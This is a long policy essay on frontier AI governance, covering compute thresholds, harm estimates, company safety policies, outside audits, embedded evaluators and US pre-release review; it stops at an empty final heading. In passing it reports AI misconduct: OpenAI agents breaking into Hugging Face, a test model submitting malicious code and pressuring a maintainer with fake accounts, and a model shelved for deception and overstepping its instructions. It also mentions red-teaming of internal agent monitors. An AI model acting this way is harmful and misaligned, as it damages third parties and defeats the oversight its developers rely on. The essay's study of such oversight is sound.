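Legislators have preferred to count the operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. A developer can estimate this number before training begins and knows it before running any tests. Applying the threshold also doesn't require agreement on what "reasonably hardened" means.

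The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with:

- 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, after one year
- 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, after two years.

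The matching model would fall below California's threshold almost immediately and below the EU's after about 15 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, falling below the EU's threshold would take just over two years. Each year, increasingly capable models can therefore fall below California's threshold, even though the number in the law stays the same.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, could still be above it. The threshold may therefore cover the models that worry people most, but outsiders can't easily confirm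 this because companies generally keep their training figures secret.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish described 10^26 as a starting point that the company had accepted when it supported SB 53. McCandlish argues that relying on 10^26 alone left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. He also says that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power used to train Claude, and he expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently. If the sixfold estimate is right, though, the lower threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

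Both laws are written to stop developers from splitting training into stages to stay under the threshold. California counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. The EU also counts fine-tuning before release and the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

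Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. This spares thousands of small businesses that adapt a model to their own work. It also leaves out someone who strips the safety training from an openly available model, which can take very little computing power and may matter more for safety than a large amount of extra training. Neither law counts the computing power a customer uses after release, even though the simulated network attack showed how much difference that can make.

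OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, which reflects ability more closely than a count of operations. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Companies would agree on a series of limits, and none would go past one until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a limit on operations, a limit on loss would take account of better training methods. But as Kaplan explains, loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more dangerous during that stage.

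### Drawing the line by expected harm

Capability and computing power are both stand-ins for harm, so it would be more direct to estimate the harm itself. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues use the formula

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They work out how much harm AI adds to each type of attack and sum the results. Then they multiply by a number for how widely the developer releases the model. It is 1 if anyone can buy access, 2 if the developer publishes the weights, and nearly 0 if only the developer's own staff can use the model.

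Their worked example is Mythos Preview. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and suppose the model would add 10%, or 5,000 more. They take the 60% success rate from the simulated network attack and put the damage at $4 million per success. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Nine other types of attack, from phishing to sabotage of power grids, bring the total to $67.9 billion if anyone can buy access.

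Publishing the weights would double that to $135.8 billion. Safety filters would reduce it to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted users would reduce it to $0.32 billion. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

Only two of the inputs have much outside evidence behind them. One is the 60% success rate, which comes from ten attempts in a simulation. The other is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the other numbers themselves. These guesses include the number of attacks of each type, how many more AI would cause and how well vetting keeps criminals out. The result for vetted users, for example, depends on guesses that vetting would let through 0.1% of the harm from unskilled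 attackers and 9% of the harm from the most sophisticated ones.

Some of these choices make an enormous difference:

- Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of a network attack gives 8.4% instead of 60%. Using that figure would cut the harm from attacks on large companies' networks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.
- The total counts only extra attacks. If the model also helped existing ransomware gangs succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%, it would add another $20 billion.
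- Anterola and colleagues leave out any benefit to defenders. If AI prevented three-quarters of the extra harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

More seriously, the method barely distinguishes a dangerous model from a weaker one. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, mostly through phishing and other simple fraud. A limit of $1 billion would have ruled out public access to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had been selling since February and which failed all ten of its attempts at the attack. Either the limit is far too low or the guesses are far too high. This may be why Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum on the simulated attack rather than the dollar figures.

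The formula seems most useful for comparing ways of releasing the same model. It also shows what a developer would have to prove. A company that says vetted access makes its model safe should be able to show how many criminals get through the vetting, how often users evade its monitoring and how well it protects the weights from theft.

Anterola and colleagues don't give a number for biological weapons. Attacks are so rare that there is hardly any record to work from, and no reliable test covers every step from planning an attack to releasing a pathogen. The chances of success at each step also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has four steps and an amateur has a 10% chance at each. One attempt in 10,000 would succeed. If a model made success at the planning step certain, one in 1,000 would. One person could reasonably say that the model had made attacks ten times more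 likely to succeed, and another that amateurs would still almost always fail.

### No agreed level of acceptable risk

Even a perfect estimate of harm would need a limit to compare it with. Anterola and colleagues take their $1 billion limit from SB 53 and a similar New York law, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, the damage must come from a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues add up a year of mostly small crimes. More importantly, the legislators were defining which risks companies must address, not how much damage an AI model may cause each year.

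A limit of this kind would have to specify what it applies to as well as how high it is. If each model may add $1 billion a year in expected harm, and six companies each offer four models, the total could reach $24 billion a year without anyone breaking the rule. An industry-wide limit would avoid this, but somebody would have to divide it among competitors.

The Seoul commitments left any such limit to the companies. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues that the world's frameworks for managing these risks were "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Aviation regulators had decades of accidents to learn from when they chose their limits, and AI companies have nothing comparable. This shortage of data makes estimates of the risk poor, but a government could still decide how many deaths or how much damage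 would be too much, and then ask developers how confident they are of staying below that limit.

### Who may move the line

Companies can currently change most of the thresholds themselves. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

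OpenAI reasons that withholding a dangerous model may protect nobody if a similar one is already available, which is sometimes true. But the clause lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others. If several developers adopted it, each could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than the worst competitor's and still keep its promise.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the 2025 version, it could deploy a model only if the model was well below the relevant thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer stopped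 while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

Gallagher quotes a second reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could force an expensive slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to it. But if he is right about the pressure, it should affect any company that tests its own models under a strict rule, and it could be relieved by having someone else classify the models as well as by removing the rule.

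Gallagher argues that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. She concludes that companies writing their own rules will end up with the weakest ones. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Anthropic's actions since then don't perfectly fit either side's account. In late November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei now wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, but until such a law exists, Anthropic can end its pause whenever it likes.

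Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic itself decides whether this condition holds, and with leads of about three months, it may seldom hold for long.

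A company can also loosen a threshold by interpreting it. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that on a literal reading of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, "many models already" gave attackers significant help. But it decided that Claude Opus 4.7 was below the threshold, because the literal reading didn't match the danger it had in mind. It revised the wording in May. This may have been sensible, since a threshold that many existing models cross doesn't identify the dangerous ones. Anthropic was open about it, but the same company wrote the rule, judged its own product under it and then changed it.

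Such changes have become frequent. By July, Anthropic had reached the fifth version of its policy in less than five months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from August also lists a new threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive and another senior official propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust that elects most of the board's members. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April, for instance, the trust gained the power to ask for outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.

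Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. It added manipulation to the risks it covers and extended its safety reviews to some models that only its own staff use. It said it wanted to cover more risks and define its thresholds more sharply. Like its competitors, it warned that its measures would protect society only if other companies adopted similar ones.

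Gallagher objects to what Google did afterwards. Google had promised a new evaluation whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the old evaluations still applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had done more safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google kept the same threshold but didn't publish a new check against it.

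Governments can change their own thresholds, but at very different speeds. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through secondary legislation, unless the EU's Parliament or Council objects, and the AI Act lists better algorithms as a reason to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, while the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold. In Washington, the director of the NSA decides which models have crossed a classified hacking threshold, so the public may never learn that the threshold has changed.

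Anthropic concludes in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. Until that oversight exists, it would help if a developer could tighten its thresholds whenever it liked but needed an outside body's approval to loosen them. That body should not profit from the decision, and the old threshold would apply until it approved the change. The developer could still loosen a badly written rule if it persuaded the outside body that the change was justified.

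## Testing the model and auditing the developer

A threshold has no effect until someone tests whether a model has crossed it. Developers run most of these tests, and the outsiders who check the results have very different amounts of access. Some outsiders test the model, while others audit the developer's security, monitoring and release decisions. Audits matter because a company whose model passes every test could still fail to notice someone stealing the model's weights.

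### What each tester can see

A tester's access can be anything from the product that customers use to a desk inside the company.

| Access | What the tester can examine | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The finished product, with its filters | Anyone, including unpaid researchers |
| Early | A model before its release | METR, for some models; CAISI and UK AISI, by agreement |
| Model internals | The weights and the activity inside the model | The developer's staff; anyone, if the developer publishes the weights |
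| Company records | Code, private risk reports and interviews with staff | Visiting evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| A desk inside | Training and decisions as they happen | METR at Anthropic since October 2026 |

Developers have all of this access and can test a model throughout its training, but they profit from a reassuring result. A government centre doesn't profit from the result, and it may know things about weapons that officials would never share with a company. Paid outside firms can hire specialists quickly, but they will want the client's next contract. Unpaid researchers don't depend on the developer for work, but they usually see only the public product, and the developer can close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "safe harbors", legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow established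 practice.

Limited access makes some mistakes hard to avoid. If a researcher asks a public chatbot for help with a pathogen and it refuses, the researcher can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Even a researcher with access to the bare model can miss things. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that an agent also includes the software around the model, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She adds that reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

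Most outsiders still work with public products and public information. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who offer more access typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the tester may publish.

### Government tests with private results

In August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In its announcement, the government said the institute would give the companies feedback on safety, but did not promise a public report. Later that year, the American and British institutes published joint findings on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but public reports on American models tested under such agreements have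 since been scarce. In September 2025, CAISI published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without an agreement because anyone can download them.

There are good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and the NSA classifies its hacking benchmark partly for similar reasons. A centre that depends on voluntary access may also hesitate to embarrass the companies that grant it. But UK AISI, which also depends on voluntary access, published Mythos Preview's success rate on the simulated network attack while Anthropic was still withholding the model from the public.

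CAISI could withhold dangerous details and still publish which models it tested, for how long, with what access, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Without this information, outsiders can't tell a model that passed from one that CAISI never had time to test.

### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the fullest proposal for checking developers from outside. It calls for private auditors with deep access to confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge developers' practices against company policy, the law and industry best practice. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that test or certify products, including METR and UL Solutions, and would probably gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

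The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would look at the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions, because a model can do harm even if only the developer's staff use it. Suppose a developer says only 20 employees can copy its model's weights. Testing the model can't confirm this. An auditor would have to read the access logs, interview the security team and perhaps try to copy the weights from an ordinary employee's account.

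Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how far the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | Access and trust | Status when proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides; mostly covers a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word; covers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
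| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust, across the full range of systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The lower levels can catch an honest company's mistakes but would struggle with a dishonest company. In 2025, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith. METR said its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

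Auditors with deep access have to keep secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise material that nobody outside the company may read. METR (2026) already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

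Results would also expire. If an auditor approved a model's filters in March and the developer replaced them in April, the approval would lapse automatically. This seems essential when a developer like Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy several times in five months.

The most serious objection is that auditors have too little to audit against. Accountants compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no comparable methods exist for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Developers report scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends), but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and that developers should publish their evidence so that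 many people can argue over it.

Cotra is probably right about claims that a model won't seize control. Her objection is weaker for plainer claims that an auditor could check today, such as claims about who can copy the weights, whether the monitoring was switched on, and whether the company ran the tests it promised. The danger is that a company passes an audit of its access controls and logs and then advertises its model as "audited for safety".

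### Keeping auditors independent

Developers would normally choose and pay their own auditors, as most companies do in finance. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry. They also call for other ways of paying auditors.

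The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, factories hired their own environmental auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did.

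For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for being accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it didn't, and the plants they audited started to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or pooled funding would achieve alone. Repeating a measurement is also much easier with smoke than with an AI system. Two competent evaluators might run the same tests on a model and still disagree about how dangerous it was, with no instrument to settle the matter.

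Random assignment is also difficult in practice because it needs auditors who can replace one another. Very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and a specialist in biological weapons can't stand in for an expert on network security. Politics can be another obstacle. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to some securities so that banks could no longer choose their own, but the final law ordered a study instead.

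Pooled funding would be an easier first step. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each paid $20 million a year to an independent fund, the fund would receive $120 million a year, or 12 times CAISI's annual budget. It would need trustees whom the companies could not appoint or remove.

Somebody would still have to check the auditors' work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI, with standards that the government approves and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some evidence suggests that inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign accounting firms that the PCAOB could inspect with firms in countries that kept its inspectors out. The firms it could inspect were more likely to warn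 that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls.

### What outside checks have found

Outsiders have found problems that developers missed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in July and August. One researcher came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents and explained them in a 61-page report for the company.

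OpenAI then widened its monitoring, as it explained in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It also said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). The exercise examined the system only as it stood on 21 July, so it is good evidence that auditors with access find real flaws, but not that OpenAI's present system is sound.

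Like OpenAI, Anthropic had such problems. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in March.

Outsiders can also find faults in an argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, which argued that the company's models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and expected Anthropic to change the public version. A company's own staff might have raised the same objection, but the public would probably not have heard about it.

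The developer's choices about access still affect what an outsider can discover. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI planned for it to spend two days on site. OpenAI then let METR return twice because the first set of data had limitations. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the published account would have been less reliable, and readers would have had little chance of correcting it.

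Testers can sometimes do useful work without visiting the developer. Gray Swan, a security startup, compares how often different AI agents cheat on their tasks, and in December 2026 it reported large differences between models. An audit of a company can't replace such tests, because one company may sell models that behave very differently. But a developer that wanted a better score could train its models on similar tasks without making them more honest elsewhere.

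### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are supposed to give outsiders a continuous view of the developer. Under the commitment Amodei made in September 2026, their job is to check that Anthropic keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there was no settled way to fund them.

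In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's. According to EconoTimes, six METR staff have desks and company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close to this. It took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget.

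Accenture has a clearer conflict of interest. In December 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude to businesses, and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. A damaging evaluation of Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. An accounting firm with a similar business relationship with a client would have trouble showing that it was independent.

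The first major findings came on 5 November, from an assessment that METR had started in August, before Amodei made his commitment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, such as figures on computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

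Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is also roughly a doubling of research speed. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two overall "plausible". METR used figures in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

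A reader of the public version of Anthropic's risk report would have thought the threshold was further away than the company privately believed. METR's evaluators could find this discrepancy only because they had seen both versions. The public statement was not false, however, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

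The public can't properly check METR's reasoning. Anthropic is not allowed to veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose this because its terms let it say whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depend on the redacted material.

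Anthropic said it had removed information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern if faster AI progress is itself dangerous, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR had fewer difficulties in its spring pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The disputes may get harder as evaluators see more, because the evidence that best explains a company's progress is often what its competitors most want.

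An independent body could rule on disputed redactions. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending unredacted audits to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Either would be better than giving the company under evaluation the final say.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have dated or lived with, METR would probably have to withdraw. He also thinks it has too few staff. METR has questioned Anthropic's threshold and complained about the redactions, which is evidence that it can still be candid. But neither criticism forced Anthropic to withdraw a product, so METR's independence has not yet been tested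 in a case with that consequence.

Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. Embedding evaluators remains voluntary until governments adopt such measures.

### Checking the testers

Testers can also cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access enabled and its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted, but the maintainer had never agreed to take part.

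In its assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That description fits the model's behaviour but is little help in judging the institute's. Evaluators have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so they sometimes run it in a more dangerous form than customers receive. An evaluator could reduce the danger by keeping such tests off the internet unless a named official approves an exception, having a person watch any test with internet access, and promptly notifying anyone the model contacts.

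Evaluators are also attractive to thieves because they may hold secrets from several competing developers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

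METR and UK AISI deserve credit for disclosing what had gone wrong, but they also decided what to investigate and how to describe it. Anthropic's account of the July incident wasn't independent either, because the company had built the model. When an aircraft crashes in Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch leads the inquiry into the cause, rather than the airline or its regulator. A serious accident during an AI test needs a similarly separate investigator.

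## Deciding whether a model may be released

In the United States, the developer still legally decides whether to release a model after testing. Some leading developers have asked Congress for a formal check, but they disagree about whether it should include the power to block a release.

### When the developer decides alone

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's formal steps. Staff test a model for the dangers the framework lists and report on its abilities and safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a chosen deputy can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process. A model classed as High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one classed as Critical, the top level, also needs them during development.

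After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI added checks that come before release. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, and wrote in September that it had held back certain larger training runs until it had stricter security. It restarted the main run on 28 August. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it widely. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal use and release to customers. The decision to release a model is therefore the last of several, and the model can do damage before then.

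In September, OpenAI made two very different decisions about new models. The first was to release GPT-6 Astra, although it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this rating meant the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests, then gave the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. It kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

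The second decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It was failing at the kind of work that was supposed to be its main selling point, since *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help.

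The two decisions can be reconciled. A developer can reduce the danger from a hacking tool by choosing its users carefully, but vetting users doesn't help much with a deceptive model, because it may deceive an honest hospital as readily as a criminal.

The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that a developer can stop a model shortly before launch even when nobody outside the company can force it to. That counts against the view that companies will always find a reason to release. But OpenAI gave up less than a company with nothing else to sell would have. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before.

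This case also gives outsiders little information about OpenAI's standard. The phrase "the bar" doesn't specify how much deception is too much, so outsiders can't check whether the next model is held to the same standard or a lower one. The public heard about the decision only because the Wall Street Journal reported it, and OpenAI then confirmed the story. Outsiders also can't tell from one refusal whether OpenAI has approved models it should have refused. To judge that, they would need a list of every model that reached the final decision, with its test results and the outcome. A regulator could require developers to keep such a list even without the power to block a release.

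Self-restraint also leaves competitors free to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. By late November, Anthropic was the one pausing releases. Each company may have been right about its own models, but customers who wanted a more capable model could go to whichever hadn't paused.

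OpenAI's head of global affairs writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory national requirements.

### The American review, step by step

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with strong hacking abilities. The White House text describes these steps:

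1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other security and science officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners".
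4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The order then rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer the government two days of access and still comply with the order. The period runs up to the day the partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum wait before public release. As Just Security notes, the order doesn't expressly state what the access is for, though press coverage suggests that officials would use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if they find a serious danger, so its text would allow a developer to release a model the day after being told it is dangerous.

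The developer could also decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the order's possible gaps. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that Meta was still outside the voluntary review later that month, when the White House pressed it to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others had done. Staying out left the decision entirely with Meta, though it doesn't prove that Meta opposed government review in principle. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the order provides no new money, and that a federal store of sensitive details about frontier models could attract hackers.

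### A finished framework that nobody published

The order left the practical details to a framework that agencies would design with developers. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was finished but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, which the public, and possibly some of their competitors, had not seen.

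The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret don't explain why an unclassified framework stayed private. Officials may have worried that the text would reveal too much about the thresholds, or they may have wanted the freedom to treat each model differently, but both are guesses. The administration could address the first concern by publishing the framework with the sensitive parts removed.

In October, Conner listed basic questions that could not be answered without the missing text, including which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In December, Microsoft was still asking for mandatory government testing. At the end of 2026, the review is legally voluntary, and the public has to judge it mostly from the order and how officials have treated particular models.

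Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) raises a different objection, which would remain even if the framework were public. The director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models have crossed it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch mistakes, and proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

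This would probably catch some technical errors. It would do less to make the assessors independent of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that relies on the department for much of its funding may hesitate to tell the NSA that a threshold is wrong. Publishing a summary of each disagreement between the assessors and the NSA would help, even if the details had to stay secret.

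### Is it licensing?

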